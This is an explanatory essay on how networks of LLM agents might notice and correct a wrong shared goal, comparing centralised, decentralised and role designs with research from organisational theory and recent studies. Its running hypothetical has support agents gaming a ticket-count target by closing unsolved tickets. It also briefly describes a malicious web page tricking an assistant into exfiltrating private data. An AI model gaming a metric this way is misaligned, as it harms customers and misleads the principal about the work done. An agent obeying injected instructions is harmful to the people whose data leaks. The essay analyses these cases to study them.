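# Whether networks of cooperating AI agents can correct their own goals: centralised and decentralised designs

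## What it means for a group of AI agents to correct its goal

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that work in a shared environment and exchange information. Computer scientists have built such systems since about 1980, and many recent ones run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Companies use them for work that crosses departments. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that processes new hires and must coordinate with a second agent that arranges computer access and a third that sets up payroll.

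The person who sets the objective for a group of AI agents can get it wrong. They may have chosen a poor measure of what they wanted, or circumstances may have changed since. Can the agents discover the error and correct the objective, and do they do this better with one agent in charge or as a group of equals? The answers depend a good deal on what "correct" means, because most of what engineers call error correction in these systems leaves the objective unchanged.

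### Agents, shared goals and principals

Reid and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that interacts with an environment through observation and action, often to achieve a specified goal. A language-model agent is a language model plus ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions (a web search, an email, a database entry) and feeds the results back to the model as text. This cycle repeats many times. A pipeline that sends a document through three language-model steps in a set order isn't an agent under this definition, because nothing in it decides what to do next.

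*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes each agent as having a language model, a set of available actions, a memory, and a rule that maps its history of actions and observations to its next action. The first entry in that history is the task specification. Training also shapes what an agent does, but the goal of a particular job is given in this text, so whoever can edit or overrule the text can change the goal.

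Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, wrote out the general procedure that these agents follow, with the goal as an explicit symbol, *g*. The agent starts from the user's request. Until some stopping condition holds, it takes an action in the light of its context and *g*, adds the result to its context, and then, optionally, updates *g*. If the surrounding software does not permit the optional step, *g* stays fixed for the whole task. In that plain case the goal is an input to every step, and no step examines it. (Even where the software does permit an update, *g* can stand for a set of goals, so the update may amount to no more than picking the next sub-goal on the list.)

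Kim and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as two or more agents, an environment they share, a pattern of who can send messages to whom, and a policy for coordinating them. The principal is the person or organisation the agents work for, and the shared goal is the objective the group is jointly meant to pursue. Some groups have no shared goal. Reid and colleagues describe networks in which a finance agent, a personnel agent and an IT agent each handle their own standing task and communicate only where their domains meet. Such a network can serve the company badly, but it has no single objective for the agents to correct.

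### A support desk with the wrong goal

Suppose a software company runs its customer support with five AI agents and tells them to reduce the number of open tickets. A ticket records one customer's problem and stays open until an agent closes it. The managers have good reason to ask for this, since an open ticket usually means a customer is waiting.

For a week, the number of open tickets falls because the agents solve problems. Then the easy problems run out, and the number keeps falling because the agents begin to close tickets without solving the problems. Four of the agents see only tickets, but the fifth also reads the complaints inbox, where customers write that nobody fixed anything and that their tickets have vanished.

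The company is the principal here, and it wants its customers to have working software. The agents' shared goal is to reduce the number of open tickets. The group is doing very well by that measure, so a supervisor who checked the agents' work against their instructions would find little wrong.

Spelling out "fewer open tickets" as "fewer customers with unsolved problems" changes the goal in every sense that matters to the customers. Perhaps a competent human employee would have known what the boss meant, and the fault lies in how the agents read the goal rather than in the goal itself. This makes little practical difference, because the agents act on the text and some reading of it. If that reading is wrong, someone has to supply a better one for all five agents.

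### The thermostat

The standard vocabulary for this comes from the study of human organisations. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) began with a thermostat set to 68 degrees, which turns the heat on when the room cools and off when it warms. Argyris called this single-loop learning, because the thermostat corrects errors without anyone questioning the order to keep the room at 68. Double-loop learning would be "the thermostat questioning its order".

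Argyris and his collaborator Donald Schön had defined the distinction more formally in 1978, in a passage that *Chris Argyris*, a reference article on the education site infed, quotes. A correction is single-loop if it lets the organisation carry on with its present policies or reach its present objectives, and double-loop if it changes the underlying norms, policies or objectives.

If the number of open tickets at the support desk jumps on a Monday and the agents work through the queue faster, they are making a single-loop correction. A checking agent also makes one when it moves a ticket that was filed under the wrong customer. In a double-loop correction, someone replaces the goal of "fewer open tickets" with one closer to what the company wants, such as "fewer customers with unsolved problems".

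Double-loop correction needs a different kind of evidence. A thermostat's thermometer, however accurate, can't show that 68 degrees is the wrong temperature to aim for. That takes other information, such as that the people in the room are wearing coats or that the owner can't pay the heating bill. Similarly, agents can't learn from the number of open tickets that this number is a bad target. They could learn it from the complaints, but their goal gives them no reason to watch the channel through which complaints arrive.

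Argyris thought that organisations build almost all their error-correcting machinery for the first loop, including management information systems, quality control, and even the audits of quality control. He also described what happens when people apply that machinery to a second-loop problem. The senior managers of a large newspaper competed with one another in ways that damaged the paper, and most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix this. Argyris doubted it, but helped them find the technical advice. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained, hidden in the new system. The managers who had most opposed talking about their rivalry admitted that the system had made people less likely to deal with that rivalry.

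The same caution applies to measurements of AI agents. Kim and colleagues define a system's error rate as the share of tasks it fails to resolve, and each benchmark fixes in advance what counts as resolving a task. If a benchmark counted closed tickets, the support desk would have a very low error rate. A good score therefore shows that a design is good at single-loop correction, but not whether it is good at double-loop correction.

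Whether a change counts as double-loop in Argyris's sense depends on what happens to the group's shared goal. A central agent may tell a worker agent to stop answering billing questions and start on password resets. The worker's own goal has changed completely, but if the purpose is still to bring down the ticket count, the group has only made a single-loop correction.

The other qualification is that Argyris attributed the rarity of double-loop learning to people's habits of trying to stay in control, win, and avoid embarrassing themselves or others. *Chris Argyris* notes that Argyris or his associates did the vast majority of the research behind this account. Language-model agents might behave similarly because they learned from human writing, or they might fail for quite different reasons. Argyris's definitions apply easily enough to machines, but applying his psychological explanation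 to them would require separate evidence.

### Correction and drift

The goal that agents actually pursue can also change without anyone deciding to change it. This is called goal drift. Suppose the five agents' instructions are still to "reduce the number of open tickets", but after thousands of messages about response times, the agents work to answer every customer within a minute, whether or not this closes any tickets.

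Goal correction differs from drift in two respects. Somebody (an agent, the group, or a human) deliberately changes the shared goal, and the change brings the goal closer to what the principal wants. A change can meet one condition without the other. Over many messages, the agents might gradually start solving customers' problems properly because customers keep asking them to. The company would welcome this, but it would still be drift because nobody chose it deliberately, and the company would have no particular reason to expect the next drift to be an improvement. The agents might also deliberate carefully and then adopt a worse goal than the one they had.

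The simplest protection against drift is to lock the text of the goal and repeat it to the agents often, but this also prevents the agents from correcting the goal. Letting them rewrite it avoids that problem, but any passing confusion could then end up in their instructions. So it makes little sense to ask whether a design keeps its goal stable without also asking what happens when the goal is wrong.

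### Four steps and two errors

For the support desk to correct its own goal, four things have to happen. An agent has to notice that the goal is wrong. It has to object, which means telling someone who can do something about it. Then the group, or whichever agent has authority over it, has to decide whether to change the goal and to what. Finally, the change has to spread, so that all five agents act on the new goal instead of the old one.

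Verbs like "notice" and "object" usually describe people. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it. The same convention works here. The fifth agent has noticed the problem if its output treats the complaints as evidence against the ticket target, but not if it just files them under "customer feedback" and carries on.

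Noticing an error should be distinguished from objecting to it, as an example from Argyris (1982), *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, suggests. In one company, managers at all levels "rounded out" the sentences in their reports to avoid upsetting the people at the top too much and to cover themselves. The result was an error that cost millions of dollars and led to the closure of major facilities. Lower-level managers had known of the error, and could foresee its consequences, several years before the crisis became public within the company. Argyris tells the story in a few lines and without names, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it does show that a group can carry on even when many of its members know it is going wrong.

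The last step can also fail. According to *Chris Argyris*, Argyris and Schön held that a discovery has to enter the organisation's memory, meaning its members' pictures of the organisation and the maps they share. Otherwise "the individual will have learned but the organization will not have done so". If the fifth support agent rewrote its own instructions to stop closing unsolved tickets, the other four would keep closing them, and the company's agents would be pursuing two different goals.

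Each step depends on the one before, so a group that is fairly reliable at each step can still often fail to complete the whole sequence. If each of the four steps independently succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the group would complete all four only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Real failures probably cluster rather than occur independently, but a design that is excellent at one step may still do poorly overall because it must also complete the others.

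A group that breaks the chain at any point makes a missed correction, in which it keeps a goal it should have changed. The opposite error is a wrongful revision, in which the group changes a goal it should have kept. Suppose the complaints came from a dozen customers angry that the agents had merged their duplicate tickets, as the company intended. If the fifth agent persuades the others to close no ticket without the customer's written consent, tickets from customers who never reply stay open, the backlog grows, and people with urgent problems wait longer.

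The two errors trade off against each other. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the present goal is wrong. Let *M* be the cost of keeping a wrong goal and *W* the cost of abandoning a right one. If the group could count on finding a better goal whenever the present one was wrong, it would do best to change the goal when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If the probability *p* that the goal is wrong is one in five, changing it is worthwhile only if keeping a wrong goal would do more than four times as much harm as replacing a right one. Real groups face a harder decision, because they may replace one bad goal with another and may misjudge *p*.

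A group can miss a needed correction if it fails at any of the four steps: noticing the problem, objecting, deciding, or spreading the change. A single early mistake can lead it to revise its goal wrongly if the later steps work as designed, with the mistaken agent objecting clearly, the group deciding promptly, and every agent adopting the change. Better ways to object and spread changes therefore help good and bad corrections equally. Only better noticing and deciding can help the group tell them apart.

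### Four designs, and where each one keeps its goal

Kim and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into four designs by who exchanges messages with whom. In an independent design, the agents work in parallel without contact, and an aggregator joins their results. In a centralised design, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the job, assigns the pieces to the other agents and checks their results. These workers communicate only with the orchestrator. In a decentralised design, every agent can message every other, and the group tries to reach consensus over several rounds of debate. Hybrid designs combine some central structure with choices left to the agents. The version Kim and colleagues tested has an orchestrator and a limited number of direct links between workers.

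An orchestrator's powers can vary widely. Kim and colleagues describe a coordination policy that determines how to combine the workers' results, whether the orchestrator can override a worker's decision, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop. That list does not include the right to rewrite the task, so we have to infer where each design keeps its goal, and who could change it, from how messages and control move.

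| Design | Where the goal sits | Who can rewrite it while work goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | A separate copy in each agent's instructions | Each agent, for itself only |
| Centralised | The orchestrator's plan; workers hold sub-tasks | The orchestrator, for everyone |
| Decentralised | A copy in each agent's instructions, plus each agent's record of the debate | Each agent for itself; the group only by agreement |
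| Hybrid | The orchestrator's plan, with parts of it in messages between workers | The orchestrator, under pressure from workers who can compare notes |

In all four cases the principal can change the instructions from outside, but only if somebody tells the principal there is a reason to.

A group with the independent design has almost no way to correct its goal from within. If the fifth support agent changes its mind about closing tickets, it can't tell the other four. In the version that Kim and colleagues studied, the aggregator joins the agents' outputs without comparing them, so a disagreement would reach the company as an unexplained inconsistency in the final report, if it showed up at all.

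If an orchestrator directs the five agents, a new goal takes effect in one place, and a single decision there can redirect the whole desk. But Reid and colleagues observe that the delegates in such a system generally don't see the full task. A worker whose instructions read "process tickets 400 to 600" may not know that the desk exists to bring down a number, or why. It can read the complaints but has nothing to compare them with. Correcting the goal then depends on whether the worker passes the complaints up and how the orchestrator interprets them.

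Some writing on human organisations suggests that a centralised group may struggle to correct its goal. Coastal Cluster's *Double loop learning in organizations*, a short annotation of a 1977 article by Argyris, lists the freedom to challenge objectives and the presence of opposing ideas to compare as conditions for double-loop learning. It adds that existing power structures often keep errors in place, and that people with power must see the value of this kind of learning before it can happen. The argument is about managers with careers to protect, so it is a reason to examine centralised designs closely but far from a finding about orchestrators.

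In a decentralised desk, each of the five agents knows the whole goal, and the fifth can show the complaints to all the others at once. No single agent can overrule it, but its proposal can be carried out only if the others are persuaded, because each agent holds its own copy of the goal. If three agents adopt the new goal and two don't, the group no longer has a shared goal. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is steering the group's activity. An orchestrator steers the group and uses messages to do so. Among peers, the same debate both informs the agents and decides what they do, so an error that becomes popular in the discussion in effect becomes the group's decision.

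The hybrid design that Kim and colleagues describe lets workers tell each other about the complaints but gives them no more authority. Three workers who report the same problem may have more effect on the orchestrator than one, but the orchestrator still controls the plan. Other hybrids could divide the authority, for example by letting workers reopen the question of the goal while the orchestrator makes the final decision.

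Any of these groups might also keep the goal in a shared memory, such as a file that every agent reads before it acts. Who can edit that memory can matter more than the pattern of messages. If all five peers can edit it, any one of them can change the goal for everybody without a debate, even though the group is nominally decentralised. If only the orchestrator can edit it, the group's control over its goal is centralised, even if the workers message each other freely. If only the principal can edit it, no agent in any of the designs can complete a correction alone.

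### Older forms of organisation

Similar designs existed before large language models. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) reviewed about 25 years of work on groups of software agents and described nine forms of organisation, four of which bear most directly on goals.

Hierarchies are the oldest way of organising agents, and the centralised design is a hierarchy with two levels. Agents lower in the tree send data up and take instructions from those above. Horling and Lesser point out that in any large hierarchy the agents at the top cannot take in all the raw data, so the ones below have to summarise it and may leave out a detail that mattered. At the support desk, a report that reads "tickets down 30 per cent, some negative feedback" would mention the complaints without saying what they were about.

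Teams come closest to the decentralised design. Their members have agreed to work towards a common goal, and their roles may change as events unfold, while the high-level goal usually stays much the same. The more careful systems of this kind gave agents an explicit representation of the shared goal and rules about it. In STEAM, which Milind Tambe published in 1997, agents announce a joint task and wait until all those involved have committed to it. An agent that later finds the task is finished, impossible or irrelevant must tell the others before acting on the discovery. This rule lets agents abandon a goal together, which is a good part of what goal correction requires, but it does not supply a new goal or specify how an agent would judge a task irrelevant.

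In a federation, each group of agents gives some of its autonomy to a delegate and deals with the outside world only through it. This is a hybrid, but its links differ from those in the hybrid that Kim and colleagues tested, because only the delegates talk across groups. An ordinary member's objection can therefore reach other groups only if the delegate passes it on.

Markets are unusual in that buyers and sellers have no shared goal to correct. They typically compete, and they keep authority over their own affairs, though they accept the decisions of whoever runs the auction. If the outcome is bad for the people who set up the market, they have to change its rules or prices. Designers who find goal correction too hard might use a market instead, but they would give up having agents that knowingly work for a common purpose.

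Horling and Lesser compared these forms mainly by how they affect performance, overhead and flexibility when agents pursue given goals. They reported that researchers generally agree that no one type of organisation suits every situation.

### Authority and roles

Whether a group of agents is centralised is a separate choice from whether each agent has a fixed job or does as it sees fit. Horling and Lesser define an organisation as a collection of "roles, relationships, and authority structures", and the roles can vary independently of the authority structures. Kim and colleagues likewise treat the pattern of communication and the specialisation of agents as separate dimensions of design.

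A fixed role is a function that an agent receives before work starts and cannot change. A self-chosen role is one that the agent picks based on the task and what the other agents have done. Reid and colleagues list three ways to distribute tasks: the designer assigns them in advance, a supervising agent assigns them as work proceeds, or the agents choose their own.

Agents under central authority can still have a good deal of choice. In the contract net, a 1980 protocol that Horling and Lesser describe, an agent with a large task splits it up and announces the pieces. Other agents decide which pieces to bid for, and the first agent picks among the bids. The winners may split their pieces again in the same way. This produces a hierarchy in which every contract has an agent in charge, but no agent has to take a job it did not bid for. Agents can also have fixed roles without a commander. Reid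 and colleagues mention software that assembles a swarm of equals by giving each new agent instructions for a particular role, which the software derives from the group's overall goal.

Authority determines what an agent can do to correct a goal once it has seen that something is wrong, and roles determine which agent, if any, is in a position to see it. The fifth support agent reads the complaints because somebody gave it that inbox. If the agents chose their own queues, with or without an orchestrator above them, quite possibly none would choose the complaints, because reading a complaint does not close a ticket.

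## What fixed and self-chosen roles do to a group's ability to change

Software for building groups of language-model agents usually gives the agents fixed roles. *Agentic Hives* (2026) names four well-known packages (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and Swarm) in which a designer chooses the roles in advance, such as planner, coder and reviewer, and hard-codes how they interact. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes the same practice in structured software engineering, in fields that require reliability and consistency, and even in systems for emotional-support conversations.

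*Agentic Hives* argues that these packages have no principled way to adapt when the mix of tasks changes or one kind of agent becomes redundant. For instance, if a new product tripled the support desk's billing questions, the only billing agent could fall further behind while the password agent had nothing to do. But moving agents to where the work is would still be single-loop correction. Free roles help with goal correction only if they make agents better able to notice that the goal is wrong or to do something about it.

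### Four ways to hand out roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares assigned and self-chosen roles in about 25,000 task runs, with eight language models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Its main comparison is between four protocols, or rules for who decides what and in which order.

In the Coordinator protocol, one agent reads the task and assigns a role to each of the others, which then work in parallel. In Sequential, the agents work one after another in an order the experimenter sets. Each reads the finished work of all the agents before it, then picks its own role or sits the task out. In Broadcast, all the agents announce their intended roles at once, read each other's announcements, and then make a final choice. In Shared, they all choose at the same moment, using only a record of who did what in earlier tasks.

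A separate language model graded each result from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. The quality score is the sum of the four grades divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1. The pilot used eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, and its scores are averages over the two hardest of four task levels. The later run used 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave them tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security architecture.

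| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | Quality, pilot | Quality, later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent, after reading finished work | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after reading announcements | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | Each agent, from past records only | 0.503 | not reported |

Sequential scored 13 per cent higher than Coordinator in the pilot and 14 per cent higher in the later run, where the gap was about 1.7 grade points out of 16. Dochkina found similar gaps with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

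Dochkina explains the ranking by the information each agent has when it chooses. An announced intention may change, a record of past roles may not fit the present task, and a coordinator's plan depends on one agent's judgement. An agent that has read finished work knows what has been done, so it can supply what is missing, much as a sports team late in a draft picks a player who complements those already taken. In Shared, agents couldn't see each other's choices and duplicated roles.

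The bottom half of the table makes it hard to credit self-chosen roles for this result, as Dochkina largely does, calling the assignment of fixed roles an "anti-pattern". Agents also chose their own roles in Broadcast and Shared, and they did much worse than agents in Coordinator, whose roles were assigned. Sequential differs from Coordinator in two ways, since its agents both choose their roles and read finished work before they start. Finding out which difference matters would require giving agents fixed roles while still letting them read earlier work, and none of the four protocols does that.

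A smaller comparison by Dochkina comes closer to isolating the effect of letting agents choose their roles. Groups of eight agents either had fixed roles or chose their own in a free-form mode. With fixed roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both scored 0.574. With free roles, Claude, the stronger model, rose by only 3.5 per cent to 0.594 (about a third of a grade point out of 16), while GLM-5 fell by 9.6 per cent to 0.519.

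Dochkina concludes that groups need rigid structure when their agents fall below a threshold of capability. This may be right, but the evidence is thin. It rests on two models, and one of them, GLM-5, did 12.2 per cent better under Sequential than under Coordinator, so it could apparently use its freedom well when it had finished work to look at. The explanation is also inconsistent. Dochkina attributes the threshold partly to agents' ability to judge their own competence, and points out that Claude agents sat out 8.6 per cent of the time and GLM-5 agents only 0.8 per cent. But the paper also blames the poor results of weaker models on sitting out too often.

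### A mission that never changes

Dochkina acknowledges that the grades have limits. Language models may share biases as judges, such as a preference for long answers, and no humans checked the grades. All the tasks are synthetic, so it's unclear whether the ranking would hold in a real business.

The larger limit for goal correction is that every group kept the mission it was given. The judge also graded how much each result contributed to that mission, and Claude and DeepSeek groups under Sequential scored 4 out of 4. The support desk would get the same score for closing tickets, and an agent that argued against the mission could hardly have raised that score.

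Dochkina's description of the design lists changes of regulation and priority among the shocks that groups would face. A change of priority is fairly close to a change of goal, but it comes from outside, so it would test whether a group can adopt a new goal rather than find one itself. But the reported recoveries cover only three other shocks: removing random agents, removing the best-connected agent, and swapping the model behind a quarter of the agents. Groups of 32 agents recovered from each within one round. Each protocol also has a resilience score (0.829 for Sequential, 0.774 for Coordinator), but Dochkina doesn't say which shocks went into it.

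The hardest tasks are more interesting here because the group has to form some view of what it should be trying to achieve. These tasks have no single correct answer and involve stakeholders who want different things, such as a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief who disagree about resources. Scores under Sequential were much lower on these tasks, falling from 0.875 to 0.594 for Claude groups and from 0.829 to 0.629 for DeepSeek groups. For these models, Dochkina reports Sequential's advantage over Coordinator only on the easier multi-phase tasks, so we don't know whether it holds when the goal itself is in dispute.

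Dochkina's agents also rarely kept a role. Groups of eight came up with 5,006 different role names over the experiments, and in one series of ten tasks, 16 Claude agents took 115 different roles. Different names don't always mean different work, so the true variety is probably smaller. Dochkina sees this as a strength, since a language model loses nothing by changing its specialism, but it may make a wrong goal harder to notice. The fifth support agent became suspicious because it read the complaints every day and could compare them with the falling ticket count. An agent that switches from billing analyst to password specialist during the day may see only one of forty angry messages and never learn about the rest.

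Free choice lets an agent decline a task. In a representative run under Sequential, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to withdraw, while under Coordinator all 60 had orders to stay out. An agent that withdraws has judged that it has little to add, not that the task is a mistake.

### Mechanistic and organic organisations

Sociologists have asked similar questions about companies. In *The Management of Innovation*, Burns and Stalker (1961) described two opposite types of management, which they called mechanistic and organic.

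A mechanistic organisation divides its work into specialised functions and defines the rights, duties and methods of each. Superiors send instructions down and receive information from below, and only the people at the top are supposed to know how everything fits together. In an organic organisation, people keep redefining their tasks as they work with each other, and nobody can dismiss a problem as someone else's responsibility. They give information and advice more often than orders, and anyone in the organisation may have knowledge that matters.

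Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic type suited stable conditions and the organic type suited changing ones, where problems keep arising that no existing job covers. They insisted that neither is best everywhere. The organic type makes heavier demands on people, and many of its managers were anxious about what they were supposed to be doing and longed to have it defined more clearly.

The most useful part of Burns and Stalker's account for goal correction is their remark that specialists in a mechanistic organisation tend to pursue "the technical improvement of means" and lose sight of what the organisation is trying to achieve. A design engineer told them that designers considered a design finished once they had handed it to production. If a salesperson later reported a fault, the designers treated it as an annoyance caused by that person rather than as a sign that something was wrong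 with the design. A support agent whose role is "close tickets" may treat a complaint about closed tickets in much the same way.

This favours flexible roles, but Burns and Stalker found that when an organisation loosens its chain of command, shared beliefs about its values and goals hold it together instead. An organic firm could therefore be quick to change who does what but slow to change its purpose, because changing the purpose would weaken what holds the firm together. Burns and Stalker don't test this, but Dochkina's groups have the same structure, in which agents choose their own roles but only humans may change the mission.

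There are two reasons to be cautious about relying on the theory. Kessler, Nixon and Nord (2017), in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, reviewed the empirical studies that used it and found that researchers had measured the two types inconsistently, which makes their results difficult to combine. The theory, like Argyris's, also concerns people rather than AI agents.

### How an organisation learns from members who disagree

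*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a simulation to give a more precise account of why an organisation needs members who haven't yet adopted its views. It models an organisation as a set of members and a "code", meaning the beliefs embodied in the organisation's rules and procedures. Members learn from the code, which also changes in response to them.

The model begins with an external reality that has 30 dimensions, each set at random to 1 or −1. Each of 50 members holds a belief about every dimension, which may be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The members' beliefs start out random, and the code starts at 0 on every dimension. Each round then has two parts.

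- Members move towards the code. Wherever the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability *p*₁. March calls this socialisation.
- The code moves towards its best-informed members. The model picks out the members whose beliefs match reality on more dimensions than the code does. If most of this superior group disagree with the code on some dimension, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *k* is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who don't.

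If *p*₂ is 0.5, for example, a margin of one dissenter gives the code a 50 per cent chance of changing, and a margin of three gives it 87.5 per cent. Neither the members nor the code observe reality directly, so all the improvement comes from the code copying members who happen to be right about more things, and from members copying the code.

Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, even if what they agree on is false. The organisation knows most in the end when the code learns quickly and the members learn slowly. A member who adopts the code at once usually gains, since the code is more accurate than the average member. But the code can learn only from members who differ from it. If they conform too soon, they give up their correct minority opinions along with their mistakes, and the code never learns the correct ones.

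March also mixed fast learners (*p*₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (*p*₁ = 0.1). The mixed organisation ended up knowing more than one in which everyone learned at the mixed group's average rate. Before beliefs converged, the slow learners supplied most of the improvement and the fast learners got most of the benefit, so no individual had an obvious reason to be slow. This is a problem in a company, but it may be easier to solve with AI agents, because a designer can instruct some of them to keep their views for longer.

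Convergence is more dangerous when reality changes. March gave each dimension of reality a 2 per cent chance of flipping each round. With a fixed membership, the code at first became more accurate, but as everyone came to agree with it, the organisation could no longer adapt, and its knowledge decayed until it was no better than chance. When March replaced members at random, each with a 10 per cent chance per round, the code stayed moderately accurate. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, and they helped only because their beliefs differed.

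The dimensions in March's model are facts about the world, so applying the model to goals means counting "what the principal wants" among those facts. For the support desk, one dimension is whether closing a ticket means that the customer is happy, and the company's instructions are wrong about this. If all five agents absorb the instructions perfectly on their first day, no disagreement is left for anyone to learn from.

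March's model has no roles either, but it suggests, unexpectedly, that fixed roles could help a group keep learning. A fixed role with its own source of information can act like slow socialisation. The agent with the complaints inbox keeps seeing things that the others don't, which may keep its opinion distinct. Dochkina's Sequential agents read everything their predecessors produced. This is excellent for fitting their work together on one task, but over hundreds of rounds it might make their views converge too early. Dochkina measured how well groups carried out tasks, while March studied whether an organisation keeps learning, so both could be right.

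Language-model agents also start from a worse position than the members in March's simulation. His members begin with random beliefs, whereas five copies of one language model with the same instructions begin with nearly the same ones. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy would therefore add hardly anything new, unlike turnover in the simulation. March warns that turnover loses much of its value if the recruits are already close to the code. To get useful turnover, the company would probably have to bring in a different language model or give the new agent different information.

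### Who counts as better informed

In March's model, the code learns from members who really are better informed, which is a generous assumption. The simulation can identify these members because it contains the right answers. A real organisation that could check everyone's beliefs against reality would not need to learn from its members. Real organisations have to use some substitute for knowledge to choose whom to learn from, and that substitute may be bad.

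*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) extended March's original program. In one set of runs, the organisation chose the members who shaped its code partly by seniority instead of by knowledge alone. This did only slight harm in a stable environment, because long-serving members had absorbed a fairly accurate code, which made seniority a rough but usable sign of knowledge. When seniority was the only criterion, however, the organisation could not learn at all. In a changing environment, learning fell steadily as seniority counted for more, because senior members' knowledge was out of date. Judging members by their whole record instead of their recent results did similar damage.

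If the support desk let its most successful agents revise the instructions, and measured success by tickets closed, the agent that closed the most tickets without solving them would have the most influence over the goal. A wrong goal also distorts the measure of success that the group would use to choose who can correct that goal.

Rodan also compared three rules for when members could try out new beliefs at random. In a changing environment, only unrestricted experimentation sustained learning, because both restrictions left settled errors untested. One restriction allowed experiments only on questions where the organisation's code had no settled view, which could help preserve existing knowledge. Organisations that followed it stayed below 10 per cent on a scale where zero is random guessing and 100 per cent is complete knowledge. Those that let members experiment only where the members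 themselves had no opinion reached about 12 per cent. Too much unrestricted experimentation also did harm, because members kept discarding correct beliefs. Similarly, agents that may improvise only where their instructions give no guidance will never test the instructions themselves, including any wrong goal written in them.

### The case for bounded agents

There are still good reasons to restrict agents. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, argue that developers should build AI systems from many deliberately limited agents instead of a single very capable one. Developers should clearly define what each agent can observe and do, and what it is trying to achieve. A kind of contract would set out which inputs the agent accepts, which tools and data it may use, what it must report, and how others can check its output.

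The main advantage is that people can check such a system piece by piece. It's hard to establish that a large general model will never do anything harmful, but easier to establish that an agent that resets passwords never reads the billing records, because software can block or log every attempt. If something goes wrong, people may be able to tell which agent was responsible from the logs of messages between agents. Limits can also prevent any one agent from having a dangerous combination of abilities. Hyland and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that can read private data, take in untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. A malicious web page could trick it into sending out the private data, but not if those abilities were split among three agents.

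Hyland and colleagues also expect bounded agents to correct each other by criticising one another's work and testing it for weaknesses, which they compare to an immune system. At the support desk, one agent might have to confirm that a problem is solved before another can close the ticket. This would catch many false closures if the contract defined "solved" properly. But somebody writes the contracts to serve the goal, and checking that every agent kept to its contract doesn't show whether the contracts serve the customers.

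Fixed roles can still help a group correct its goal, because a designer can assign an agent to question it. The fifth agent's contract could require it to read all the complaints and report each week on whether the ticket target still makes sense. In a group that chooses its own roles, the agents may well leave this job unfilled, as they did with the complaints inbox.

Hyland and colleagues discuss several weaknesses in their argument. They note that specialists can be brittle when circumstances change, and would therefore keep more general agents or humans available and train the specialists to recognise the limits of their competence. Bounded agents can also behave unexpectedly when they interact. An orchestrator with unrestricted information and authority over all the other agents would recreate the single powerful agent that the design was meant to avoid. Their position paper offers reasons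 and analogies rather than an experiment comparing bounded groups with others.

Role theory, a framework in social psychology, holds that people act according to the expectations that come with a role, and that the role depends on who else is there. A manager who is blunt in meetings may be meek at home. The same may be true of language models, in which case a test that accurately describes how an agent behaves alone may not predict how it behaves in a group. A developer could find that an agent refuses to close unsolved tickets when tested by itself, then see it close them when it works alongside four agents that do so all day and expect it to do the same.

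A developer can freeze each agent's role by resetting it often and holding it to its original instructions. The group then loses much of its value, because agents that can't adapt to each other can't develop a new division of labour or pick up useful differences in outlook. If the developer lets roles evolve instead, the group keeps those benefits, but tests on single agents become less useful for predicting its behaviour, and the changing roles may cause its goals to drift. This argument is speculative, because it relies on an analogy between people and language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it some support, reporting that even systems with assigned roles regularly behave in ways that nobody designed.

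I think the dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because a group can fix its agents' permissions without fixing their roles. The support company could forbid all five agents to delete customer records and still let them choose among billing, passwords and complaints. Most of the guarantees that Hyland and colleagues want come from limits on access, which hold whatever role an agent chooses. These limits don't protect the agent's judgement within them, including its judgement of the goal.

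*Roles with Rails* (2026) proposes another compromise, a system called SERO that can add, remove or edit roles. It keeps a change only if it satisfies certain structural contracts and measurably raises the task score. This is a sensible way to improve a group's performance at a given task, but it works poorly for goal correction, because a role that exists to question the score will seldom raise it. If the support desk used ticket closures as its score, the rule would reject an agent that read complaints instead of closing tickets.

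### Equals that do not stay equal

Letting agents choose their roles doesn't give them equal influence. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes exploratory experiments in which language-model agents drew together on a shared canvas. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel grid and could see the whole picture. No agent had authority over another's grid, and the group had no target picture. Sessions involved 9 to 25 agents and lasted about an hour.

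Auber changed the rules over four phases. In the first, the agents had no constraints, and each drew something elaborate and explained it at length. Together, the drawings formed a collage with no common form. In the second, an agent that couldn't describe the collective picture within a set number of words had to copy a neighbour. Shapes became simpler and began to spread, and some agents were copied more than others. In the third, a separate agent observed the picture and told the others to what extent it was both surprising and easy to describe. The agents began to complete each other's shapes, and at one point they produced a cat drinking milk.

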